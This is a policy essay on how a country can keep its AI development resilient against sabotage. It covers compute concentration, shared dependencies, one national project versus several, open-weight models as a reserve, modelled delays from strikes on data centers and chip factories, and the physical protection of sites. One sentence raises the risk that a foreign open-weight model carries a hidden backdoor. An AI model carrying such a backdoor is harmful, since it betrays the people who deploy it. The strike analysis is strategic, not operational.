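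Concentration figures leave out how much compute a country has in total. If the United States lost its five largest sites, which hold up to 31% of its AI compute, it would still have about five times as much as China. Much of the remaining compute would also be in use for something other than frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, such as advertising systems and ordinary cloud customers. In an emergency, owners could turn some of it over to a developer that had lost its own.

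Scale protects the country better than it protects any one developer. Meta's Prometheus site has about 770,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 1 million that Meta's lab used in total in December 2025. The lab's total has presumably grown since, but losing Prometheus could still cripple Meta's AI development, while the country would lose only a few percent of its compute.

Single sites also keep growing. Epoch AI projects that the largest, Meta's Hyperion, will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times as many as Colossus 2 has now. Compute in the United States will become more concentrated if the largest site grows faster than the national total, so a government should recalculate the largest site's share at least once a year.

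### What more developers add

Developers in the same country usually have separate sites and staff, so an insider at one lab can't corrupt another lab's training run. Because their code, data and training methods also differ, at least in detail, a trick that ruins one model may not work on another.

Using different methods also helps protect a country from an attacker who doesn't know which project will succeed. Mazarr expects the path to superintelligence to become more varied, and thinks reaching it will probably require approaches beyond today's language models. If so, an attacker who stopped the apparent leader might miss the project that eventually succeeds.

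Chips are becoming more diverse. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), so the effective number of chip designers is below three, however the rest is divided. But the labs are also signing deals with other suppliers. Anthropic trains its models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips and has contracted for AMD capacity, and OpenAI has agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports a calculation by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan that Nvidia accounts for only 28% of the capacity in the big labs' announced deals for 2026 onward. The effective number of suppliers in those deals is nearly five, though some of the planned capacity may never be built.

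The developers may be less different than they look. In AFCEA's *Diversifying the Artificial Intelligence Market To Compete With China*, Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that the American industry could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. Corrigan's main worry is slower innovation, but his warning applies at least as much to sabotage.

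### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a country has $n$ projects, an attack campaign stops each of them with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of losing all of them is $p^n$. Now add a chance $c$ that something they all depend on fails and stops every project at once. If that doesn't happen, which has probability $1 - c$, the attacker still has to stop each project separately. The chance of losing everything is therefore

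$$c + (1 - c)\,p^n$$

With $p = 0.3$ and five projects, the chance of losing everything is 0.24% if the projects share nothing. If $c$ is 0.1, it is about 10%. The table gives the chance for other cases, with $p$ still at 0.3.

| Number of projects | No shared dependency | $c = 0.05$ | $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
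| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

When projects share a dependency, most of the benefit of adding projects comes from the second and third. Going from five projects to ten adds almost no protection, while halving $c$ nearly halves the danger. A country that already has several developers should therefore focus on reducing the risk from what they share.

Having more projects doesn't reduce the average loss. If each of five equal projects independently has a 30% chance of being stopped, the country should expect to lose 30% of its capacity, the same as with a single project. But the chance that at least one project is stopped rises to 83%, while the chance that all of them are stopped falls to about 0.2%. This is a good trade, despite the more frequent incidents, for a government that mainly fears losing the ability to develop AI at all.

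The assumption of independence is optimistic, and it matters more than the invented probabilities. A state that gets into one lab learns something about getting into the others, and in a war it might attack several on the same night. But an attacker has limited people and weapons, so each additional project may make the rest a little safer. Neither effect has a reliable estimate. I'd use the table to compare measures, but wouldn't quote its percentages as forecasts.

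### What the developers share

Cloud companies are the clearest case of suppliers that several developers share. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta has signed deals with Google and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, three of the five leading developers, therefore rely at least partly on Google's data centers. SpaceXAI and Anthropic both use Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns. If a fault in Google's systems stopped both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the effective number of developers would fall from 4.5 to about 3. That somewhat overstates the problem, since Anthropic could keep working on Amazon's chips.

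A dependency belongs in $c$ only if its failure stops work that is already under way. Many serious ones merely slow growth.

| Shared dependency | Who relies on it | Likely effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company | Two or three leading developers each | Stops their work at once, in whole or part |
| Common software libraries | Nearly everyone | A hidden flaw could disrupt many projects together |
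| A regional power grid | Every site in the region | Stops work once backup power runs out |
| Nvidia | Most developers | Existing chips keep working, but expansion slows |
| Chip factories in Taiwan | Nvidia and its main rivals | The same, for almost everyone |

The risks from several modest dependencies add up. If three dependencies each have a 4% chance of stopping every project, and they fail independently, $c$ is $1 - 0.96^3$, or about 11.5%.

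Some remedies come from competition policy. Corrigan suggests requiring cloud companies to make their systems work together so that customers can switch easily, and creating a public cloud as an alternative to the private ones. A lab that can move its work from one cloud to another in days is much less exposed to the failure of either. But if every cloud adopted the same management software to make switching easy, one flaw in it could affect them all.

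### One secured project or many private ones

Some strategists would instead bring frontier development into one well-guarded national project. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Harris and Harris, who run the advisory firm Gladstone AI, argue that private labs are too easy to penetrate and that nobody can add adequate security to them later. They say the United States has no lead over its rivals until the labs are secure. In their view, a superintelligence project would need a new data center designed for security from the start, close ties to counterintelligence, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons.

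The best argument for a single project is that its secrets are less likely to be stolen. A saboteur who wants to end a country's AI development has to stop every project, but a thief needs to get into only one. If a thief has a 30% chance against each of five equally advanced labs, the chance that at least one loses its secrets is 83%. For a single project, the chance would be 30% with the same security and perhaps 15% with twice the security. More sites, staff and copies of the weights all give thieves more ways in.

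For sabotage, the comparison favors several projects. With $c = 0.1$, five private projects have a 10.2% chance of all being stopped, while one project with the same security has a 37% chance of being stopped. A national project would have to cut its risk by almost three-quarters to match the five. That might be possible eventually, but Harris and Harris give reasons to think it would take a long time. Replacing the Chinese suppliers of key parts would take years, and a national project built with today's components could have sabotage hidden in its data centers from the start. In the meantime, the country would have moved its best people and chips into one place that wasn't yet secure.

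Merging projects also has drawbacks outside security. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) argues that state control would push AI toward military uses and away from civilian ones such as health care, and that too much compartmentalization would slow research. A rival is also more likely to see a single fortified project as a bid for dominance.

A government can choose a middle course between the extremes. Three projects get most of the protection that five do (12.4% against 10.2%), and if each project has a 30% chance of theft, having three instead of five reduces the chance of at least one theft from 83% to 66%. This suggests that keeping three or four strong developers and securing them properly is better than encouraging a dozen weak ones, though it isn't a reason to force mergers. The government could also set common security requirements while leaving the projects under separate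 management, as long as it doesn't make them all buy the same security product.

Harris and Harris themselves recommend measures that the United States could carry out without a full national project. Those seem like the better place to start, since they would be useful whichever arrangement the country ends up with.

### Countries with one or two developers

Most countries have no such choice. France has Mistral, and many others have no frontier developer at all. These countries start at the top of the table, where one more project makes the most difference. With $c = 0.1$, a second project cuts the chance of losing everything from 37% to 18%. It needn't match the first in size. A university group or public laboratory that can train a respectable model would preserve the skills and give the country something to rebuild from.

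Frazier distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, in which a country controls all its data, compute, talent and energy at home, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of them. Most countries cannot achieve strong sovereignty, because many lack the specialists and some lack the electricity. France and Italy have set up joint research with energy-rich partners for that reason. Complete self-sufficiency can also leave a country more exposed if it means putting everything on one national grid.

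Allied capacity can act as the second project. Suppose a country's only developer has a 37% chance of being stopped, and the capacity an ally has promised has a one-in-four chance of being unavailable when needed. The chance of having neither is about 9%. The main risk is that the ally won't keep its promise. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access to US chips and capped sales to most others. The Trump administration withdrew it within months. An ally whose policy can change that quickly may also keep its compute for itself in a crisis, when its own firms want it most.

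A useful agreement would therefore settle in advance how much compute the ally will provide, how soon, and who gets priority. The developer should keep copies of its models and code in the allied country, and its staff should practice working there. Ownership of the data centers also matters. A European firm that rents from the same American cloud company at home and abroad has diversified its locations but still relies on one supplier.

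European countries could pool their computing capacity, but they don't have much yet. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, roughly as much as the two largest American sites together, with most of it in the Nordic countries. It forecasts almost 21 gigawatts for 2031, with 37% in France, so a shared reserve would increasingly depend on French power supplies and politics.

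### Open-weight models as a reserve

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. If a country lost its own models, or never had any, its engineers could build on one of these instead of training a model from scratch.

The best open-weight models are close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that leading open-weight models trailed the most capable models on its overall capability index by an average of three months, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, about a model from a Chinese lab, estimates that the model's release cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier gap of six to nine months that was itself debated.

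Other measurements show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results probably better predict how it would do on unfamiliar work. All these figures also leave out the stronger models that leading labs have not released. For planning, it seems safer to assume a gap of at least six months than one of three.

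The gap doesn't measure how long recovery would take, because a download supplies the weights but usually not the training data, and never the chips or experienced staff. A country that had lost most of its compute might be able to run a downloaded model but not improve it. The model also wouldn't restore a lead, because every rival can download it too.

A model's origin also matters. A country that fears Chinese sabotage takes a risk by relying on a Chinese model, which could contain a backdoor that ordinary testing misses. Beijing could also stop future releases, though it couldn't recall copies already saved. The United States and its allies may therefore prefer an American model even if it is less capable, and they have a security reason to want at least one good open-weight developer of their own.

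Keeping such a reserve is cheap compared with building a second frontier lab. A government needs stored copies on hardware it controls, specialists to check them for tampering, and a team that has already trained one further on the chips the government expects to have left after an attack. It also has to replace the copies every few months, because a model stored when it is six months behind the frontier will be a year behind six months later.

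## Estimating how long an attack would delay development

The share of compute an attack destroys is a poor guide to how long it delays development. A country that loses 90% of its AI chips may be only three months behind two years after the attack, while one that loses none but can't get new ones may be two years behind. To assess its exposure, a government needs a way to estimate the delay from the compute lost.

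### Why lost compute and lost time differ

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, to use invented numbers. It is due to add 150 units over the coming year and 375 the year after, which would bring its total to 250 and then 625. On the first day, an attack destroys 90 units but does not damage the chip factories or construction sites, and new capacity keeps arriving on schedule.

After one year the country has 160 units. Without the attack it would have had that many after 0.4 years, since 100 + 150 × 0.4 = 160, so it is 0.6 years behind. After two years it has 535 units, which it would otherwise have reached after 1.76 years, so it is 0.24 years behind, or about three months. The delay shrinks because the country is still missing 90 units but now adds more than four times that many in a year.

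As long as deliveries keep to schedule and the loss is smaller than a year's additions, the delay is

$$D = \frac{L}{A}$$

where $L$ is the compute lost and $A$ is the amount added over the most recent year. The country doesn't have to rebuild any of the destroyed sites for the delay to shrink. It outgrows the loss, because the data centers it was already building are so much bigger than the ones it had.

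The five largest American sites have roughly 18% of the country's AI compute. If American compute grew as fast as in the illustration, losing all five would leave the country 18 / 150 = 0.12 years, or about six weeks, behind after one year. At the upper estimate of 31%, the delay would be about two and a half months.

The picture changes if deliveries stop.

| Case | Compute after one year | Delay | Compute after two years | Delay |
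|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 250 | None | 625 | None |
| Strike destroys 90, deliveries continue | 160 | 0.6 years | 535 | 0.24 years |
| No strike, deliveries stop | 100 | 1 year | 100 | 2 years |
| Strike destroys 90, deliveries stop | 10 | About 3.6 years | 10 | About 4.6 years |

The last row assumes that the country had been growing at the same rate before the attack, and so last had 10 units about 2.6 years earlier. Stopping deliveries without damaging any data centers does more harm within a year than destroying 90% of the chips. The delay also depends heavily on how long deliveries stop. If the strike is followed by one year without deliveries and then the 375 units arrive as planned, the country has 385 units after two years and is about 0.64 years behind.

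The experiments that the lost chips would have run remain undone even after the developer replaces those chips. But a developer with fewer chips drops its least useful experiments first, so AI progress slows by less than compute falls. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Under that assumption, a developer left with 10% of its compute still progresses at about 32% of its former pace.

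Under this rule, the country's research in the illustration would be a little over three months behind after one year, and about the same after two. The delay in research is smaller than the delay in compute at first, but it fades more slowly. This calculation doesn't include the effect of better models speeding up research, which matters more as AI does more of the work.

### A model of strikes on the United States and China

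*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong summarizing a longer paper, applies this reasoning to forecasts for the two countries. Its model uses as a target the "effective compute" needed to train an AI of a given level, such as superintelligence. Effective compute counts better software as well as more chips, so if a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the computation, the existing chips count double. The model then compares the dates when a country would reach the target with and without an attack.

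The chip numbers come from Romeo Dean's forecast of global compute, which the author divides among countries and sites using Epoch AI's data. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the strike, assuming the United States partly cuts off China's imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips.

The strike model bases software progress on a model by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to delay it. In the strike model, software improves faster when researchers have more compute, because they need it for experiments and increasingly for AI systems that do research. Destroying chips therefore also slows software progress.

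The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether the attack also hits the chip supply, whether it is repeated, and whether the victim pools the compute that survives.

| Attack | What it destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on chip supply | Leading chip and packaging factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if it comes late |
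| Medium | Both, once | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | By far the most effective |

As in the illustration, the minimal attack on data centers delays development only slightly, because the country adds more compute each year than the year before and most of what it will use doesn't exist yet. Destroying the leading chip factories could remove more than 90% of future compute for years, but this delays development only while the country still needs that compute. By the time AI is obviously close to superintelligence, most of the necessary chips may already be installed.

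A medium attack partly removes that limit. A country that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones again, so losing the factories hurts it even at a late stage.

In the maximal attack, the losses multiply. If the factories produce a tenth of the planned chips and the attacker destroys nine-tenths of those, only about 1% of the planned chips survive. The last few percent of a country's compute affect its pace of development most. By Gan's rule, a country that keeps half its compute works at 71% of its former pace, one that keeps a tenth works at 32%, and one that keeps a hundredth works at 10%.

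Overall, the author suggests an estimate of roughly one to five years for the delay caused by strikes on compute. The delay was three years or less in every scenario where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. A determined country would still reach superintelligence eventually, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on threats of sabotage to prevent it altogether.

To cause even these delays, an attacker would have to destroy several dozen data centers and factories, some of which consist of several buildings. That is fewer than the hundreds of targets that RAND's critics of MAIM had in mind, but far too many for a limited strike that the victim might choose to overlook. China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, and farther from home, and damaging the American chip supply would cut off many of China's own chips.

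### Pooling the compute that survives

A country that has lost most of its chips can give the rest to its leading developer. In the model, the developer gets 90% of the compute that survives and of any built afterwards, and uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

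That result is plausible because a country's leading developer normally uses only a small share of the country's compute for research. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI, the largest user among the leading labs, had about 12% of American AI compute in December 2025. In the strike model, the leading lab initially uses 37% of its compute to serve customers. A developer with OpenAI's share would therefore devote about 7.6% of the country's compute to research.

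Suppose an attack destroys 90 of the 100 units, with the losses spread evenly across owners. Pooling would give the leading developer nine-tenths of the remaining 10 units for research. That is 9 units, slightly more than it had for research before the attack. If the attack hit only the factories, pooling would give it 90 units, almost twelve times as many as before.

In practice the gain would be smaller. In the model, the government pools the chips in the same month as the attack. But a country's chips come in several makes, belong to many companies and sit in scattered buildings, some of which can run experiments but can't take part in a large training run. Even a government with the legal power to reassign the chips would need time. If reassigning them took six months, and the developer had only a tenth of its usual compute until then, the developer would lose about four months of progress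 by Gan's rule.

Pooling compute would take nearly all of it away from rival developers, ordinary businesses and research groups. The country would also lose the protection of having several projects. Pooling is a reasonable emergency measure, but a government shouldn't count the whole theoretical gain when it estimates its exposure to an attack.

### What would lengthen or shorten the delay

The assumption most likely to make the model's delays too short is that the defending country will pay whatever it takes to keep construction on schedule. The author concedes that private investors and insurers would probably be scared off. In the illustration, if deliveries fell by half after the strike, the country would be 1.25 years behind after one year and still 0.94 years behind after two, compared with 0.24 years if investment held up.

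A government could make up some of the shortfall. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that the time it takes to get a data center running matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. So after an attack, quick permits and grid connections might do more to keep investors than a tax break would, though neither approach would persuade them that the attacker won't return.

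The effect of the software forecast is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project expects very fast progress once AI can do most AI research. Its default forecast, quoted by the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, is two months between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the group estimates that ten times as much compute makes this kind of takeoff about five times faster.

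If the same relationship holds in reverse, a developer that lost 90% of its compute at the start of those two months, and got no replacements, would need ten months instead of two. By Gan's rule, it would need a little over six. So a last-minute strike on data centers alone would delay the developer by about four to eight months. This is well within the model's three-year limit, which also covers attacks on the chip supply and repeated strikes.

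If software improves more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects, the country needs more chips for longer to reach the same target. Attacks on chip factories and repeated strikes would then cause longer delays than the model estimates. A single strike on data centers might cause a shorter delay, because new deliveries would have more time to make up the loss before the target date.

Over a longer period, technical progress reduces the delay that an attack on data centers can cause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Nobody knows when that will happen.

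The model also leaves out everything but compute. An attacker might damage power stations, corrupt software or kill specialists, and any of these would add to the delay. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which considers a war over Taiwan, argues that rebuilding destroyed factories and their specialized suppliers could take many years, and that losing thousands of AI experts would plausibly set progress back by years. These are judgments, not model results, and they predate most of the recent investment in AI. In both the paper and the strike model, the chip supply is the most serious loss of equipment.

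Finally, the author chooses the share of compute destroyed, so the model can't show whether an attacker could destroy that much. This matters most for the maximal attack, where the attacker has to succeed every month. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that repeated sabotage stops working as the attacker uses up its methods and the victim strengthens its defenses. If so, the longest delays are the least likely. But a country at war might still face months of missile and drone attacks, which software patches can't stop.

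The one-to-five-year range is therefore best used to rank kinds of attack. The figures in years depend on a forecast about superintelligence, but the central finding, that interrupting replacement does more harm than destroying what exists, does not. The simple arithmetic leads to the same finding.

### How much delay would change the race

Whether a delay matters depends on how far behind the rival is and how it makes progress. In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind the leader and at first gets about 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to absorb as the gap closes.

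On those numbers, a leader keeps its lead if it loses three months but not if it loses three years. But Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The assumptions are illustrative, and a follower could close the gap at once by stealing the leader's latest model. Still, the results suggest that a country whose rival has similar compute should plan to recover within a few months, while one with much more compute than its rival can take longer.

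### Which losses a country can make good quickly

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers wait for different kinds of capacity. These estimates describe ordinary expansion, so they are only a starting point for thinking about recovery from an attack.

| What the country needs to replace | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
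| A data center | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Capacity at an existing chip factory, through a major upgrade | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The first phase of the Colossus data center in Memphis took 122 days to build, when a project of that size normally takes up to two years. But its builder was able to buy chips and power equipment from suppliers that were working normally. If a country had to replace twenty sites at once, the rebuilding projects would compete for the same transformers and construction crews.

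Chip factories are slow to replace even when money is plentiful. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that they cost little compared with what companies already spend on AI hardware, so the industry could easily afford more. The delay comes from construction, permits and machinery. Epoch AI puts the wait for the necessary equipment at 12 to 18 months. Installing it takes more time, as does the long adjustment needed to produce good chips in quantity.

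Knowledge can be the quickest thing to recover if the developer has saved copies of its weights and code. Forethought argues that a country that broke an agreement to pause AI would have a decisive head start in rebuilding if it moved its weights and algorithms to safety before others destroyed its data centers. A developer without a copy would have to repeat the training run, and it might not remember every decision that made the first one work. Experienced staff are even harder to replace.

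A country with many data centers can replace a few lost ones fairly easily as long as it keeps getting chips, power equipment and money. Protecting those supplies deserves priority over fortifying every existing site. Guarding existing sites becomes more important as the country gets closer to the AI it is trying to build, because it then depends less on next year's chips and more on the ones already running. A government that expects superintelligence within a year has more reason to guard its largest sites than one that expects it in ten.

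## Protecting data centers from physical attack

The first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies took place on March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Before sunrise, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defense research institute. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water used against the fires caused more damage. At one site, the authorities shut off the power after a fire broke out, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*.

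### Why Amazon's backups failed

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into at least three "availability zones". Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections. The zones are far enough apart that a fire in one shouldn't reach the next, but all within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. If one zone fails, the others take over its work.

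The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and the design could survive the loss of only one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company all reported disruption. If one of three equal zones fails, each of the other two has to carry 1.5 times its usual load. If two fail, the last has to carry three times its usual load, and few operators would pay to keep that much capacity idle. Accidents seldom disable two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit both, and even zones 100 kilometers apart are close together for a long-range drone.

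The damage looked manageable at first, and within three days Amazon was reporting progress in the UAE. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took that whole region offline. In September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that the March strikes had missed, and on equipment shared by the whole region. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them.

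These sites served customers, and no public evidence suggests that any of them trained frontier models, so the effect on AI development was probably small. The physical lessons still apply to training sites. A few drones put large buildings out of use for more than half a year, and fire, water and loss of power spread the damage well beyond the point of impact.

### Did Iran achieve its purpose?

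Iran's aims are uncertain. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran targeted the UAE sites deliberately, and suggests three possible motives: to harm the Gulf states and American investors, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to unsettle daily life. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon runs US military work there. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether any of the sites did military work.

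The strikes disrupted daily life for a while, and there is no public evidence of a military effect. The main dispute is about their effect on investment. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors and failed. The Gulf still has cheap energy, a good position for serving users in South Asia and East Africa, and governments willing to spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a gigawatt of computing. Soliman adds that threats can make a state invest more in a strategic industry, as Taiwan did when it built up its chip industry under five decades of threats from China. But nobody has ever bombed Taiwan's chip factories, which weakens the comparison.

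By the autumn the evidence was mixed. Work on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects had generally continued, but insurance had become much more expensive, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The UAE was considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country. OpenAI, which officials had presented as the campus's first tenant, had not signed a lease as of September, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished in Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That delay may have other causes.

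Iran seems to have made building data centers in the Gulf more expensive without stopping it. This still matters for AI development, because slower construction eventually leaves a country with less computing power than losing a few existing sites would.

### Later attacks

Data centers became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine that autumn. From September 23, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The Russian defense ministry has reported more such strikes since then, including one in Dnipro on the night of December 2, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The ministry says the Ukrainian army used the site to process intelligence. The extent of the damage is unknown.

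The Ukrainian company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center on September 23, but only about one in 20 of its customers was affected. MiroHost had reserved spare capacity outside the war, in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* Amazon's zones in Bahrain, by contrast, were all within reach of the same attacker.

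Ukraine's attacks on three Yandex data centers within one week in October came closer to AI development than any other strikes. Two sites held the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models. The sites cool their servers with outside air, so the fans may have drawn in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. Four specialists were convinced the damage was serious, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

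Yandex later said all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so, but the specialists based their view largely on the cooling design. Even by its own account, Yandex was still setting up the machines at their new sites more than two weeks after the last strike. Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building, according to Mint.

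### Distance from borders and cities

Operators publish almost no figures for the cost of physical protection, so a government will need engineers' estimates before it budgets for most of these measures. Choosing a safer location may be the cheapest option, but it helps only new sites.

Distance from a hostile border limits which weapons can reach a site and gives the defenders more time, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Drone strikes could have disabled the two supercomputers Yandex kept at Sasovo, several hundred kilometers from Ukraine, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Local conditions also matter. Of Russia's six largest supercomputers, only Sberbank's two at Skolkovo, on the edge of Moscow, are relatively safe from drones, according to an assessment reported in the same article. Others in the Moscow region are in towns that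 regularly face mass drone attacks.

Building a data center far from cities mainly protects civilians, because a strike or falling wreckage would kill fewer people. It may also make an attacker more willing to strike, since it would expect less outrage, and it can leave the site outside a city's air defenses. Being remote is only a small disadvantage for a training site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training depends far less on location than serving customers does.

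Data centers can rarely be moved once they are built. Yandex could relocate its supercomputers within weeks because they are small by current standards, but nobody could move a gigawatt site that quickly.

### Reinforced and underground buildings

Thick walls and roofs stop fragments and small warheads, and deep burial can stop larger ones. Fire precautions deserve attention first, given what happened in the Gulf. Solid walls between halls stop a fire from spreading, and air intakes that close when they detect smoke keep soot away from the chips. Specialists quoted by Meduza say liquid cooling survives a fire better than cooling with outside air.

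Even when a data center's chips are deep underground, the equipment that removes their heat and the incoming power lines remain at or near the surface. Brookings warns that hardening is expensive and may not protect against a long series of attacks by cheap drones, or against damage to the power supply outside the site.

The biggest drawback of burying a data center may be the delay, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that burial adds at least four years to a two-year project. If the cost of delay rises in proportion to a site's size, the Carnegie Endowment's figure implies that four extra years at a gigawatt site would cost more than $20 billion, nearly half the price of the site. The country would also go without the site's computing for those four years, longer than it normally takes to replace a destroyed site.

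The UAE is nevertheless considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burial makes more sense for small, valuable things, such as copies of model weights or a modest reserve cluster, than for a whole frontier site. A rival might also see burying a whole site as a bid for dominance.

### Power and cooling

Much of a data center's power and cooling equipment is usually outdoors, where an attacker can destroy it without reaching the chips. In one statement, Russia's defense ministry reported drone strikes on both electrical substations and a data center's server rooms, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*.

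Operators can build protective screens around generators and ventilation units, according to an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, who spoke to Stokel-Walker. The screens can stop fragments and perhaps a small drone, but not a missile. Adding them doesn't require changing the building, so operators can install them at existing sites fairly quickly.

Protective screens at a data center don't help if its power supply fails farther away. To guard against that, the site needs lines from two independent substations, each able to carry the full load. Ideally, it also has a spare transformer, though transformers are in short supply. Some American developers build a power plant beside the data center. This avoids the wait for a grid connection and makes distant power lines less important, but the site then depends on the plant's fuel supply, and the plant becomes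 another target.

The operator should also be able to cut power to one hall at a time. Otherwise firefighters may have to shut down a whole building, including the halls that the attack missed.

### Concealment

Oracle is opening more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but an executive said the company is reluctant to disclose all their locations (The National, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). This secrecy may hinder a poorly informed attacker, but it is unlikely to stop a state with satellites, because large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 99 large data centers from open sources.

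A data center's owner has a better chance of hiding which hall holds the training cluster, and which power lines and pumps serve it, than of hiding the site itself. Nets and screens that block the view from the air are a relatively cheap way to hide these details. The owner can also keep detailed plans out of public permit files, if the law allows it.

Hiding which customers use a data center is less clearly useful. RUSI explains that a military may lawfully attack a data center with both civilian and military users only under certain conditions, including that the military benefit exceeds the civilian harm. Cloud companies don't reveal which customers use which building, so an attacker can't tell whether these conditions hold, but Iran attacked anyway. A developer that keeps military work out of its training sites, and says so, removes one justification for striking them, though this won't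 reassure a rival that fears the AI itself.

### Guards and counter-drone equipment

Guards, fences, cameras and alarms keep out intruders. They are worth having because in peacetime, in a country far from any front line, a saboteur is a more likely danger than a missile. They should also protect the substation and water supply, which may be outside the fence. An operator can add guards within weeks, and they cost little compared with the site. Guards can't stop an attack from the air, but an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most industry security standards still concentrate on controlling physical access.

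Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone, but stopping it is harder. Jamming blocks the radio signals a drone relies on, but some newer drones don't transmit any control signals. Shooting a drone down close to the building can still cause damage when the wreckage falls.

Most data center operators aren't allowed to jam or shoot down drones, because aviation law generally forbids this without official permission, as Stokel-Walker reports. The rule makes sense in peacetime, since jamming can interfere with aircraft and phones. But a guard who has to call a ministry when a drone is two minutes away is unlikely to get permission in time to stop it.

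A government could station police or soldiers with legal authority to stop drones at the largest sites, or license trained private operators under strict rules. It should decide in advance who may act, how close a drone must come before they do, what to do when aircraft are nearby, and who is liable for damage. Changing the law costs little but may take months or years, so the government should start before it buys the equipment.

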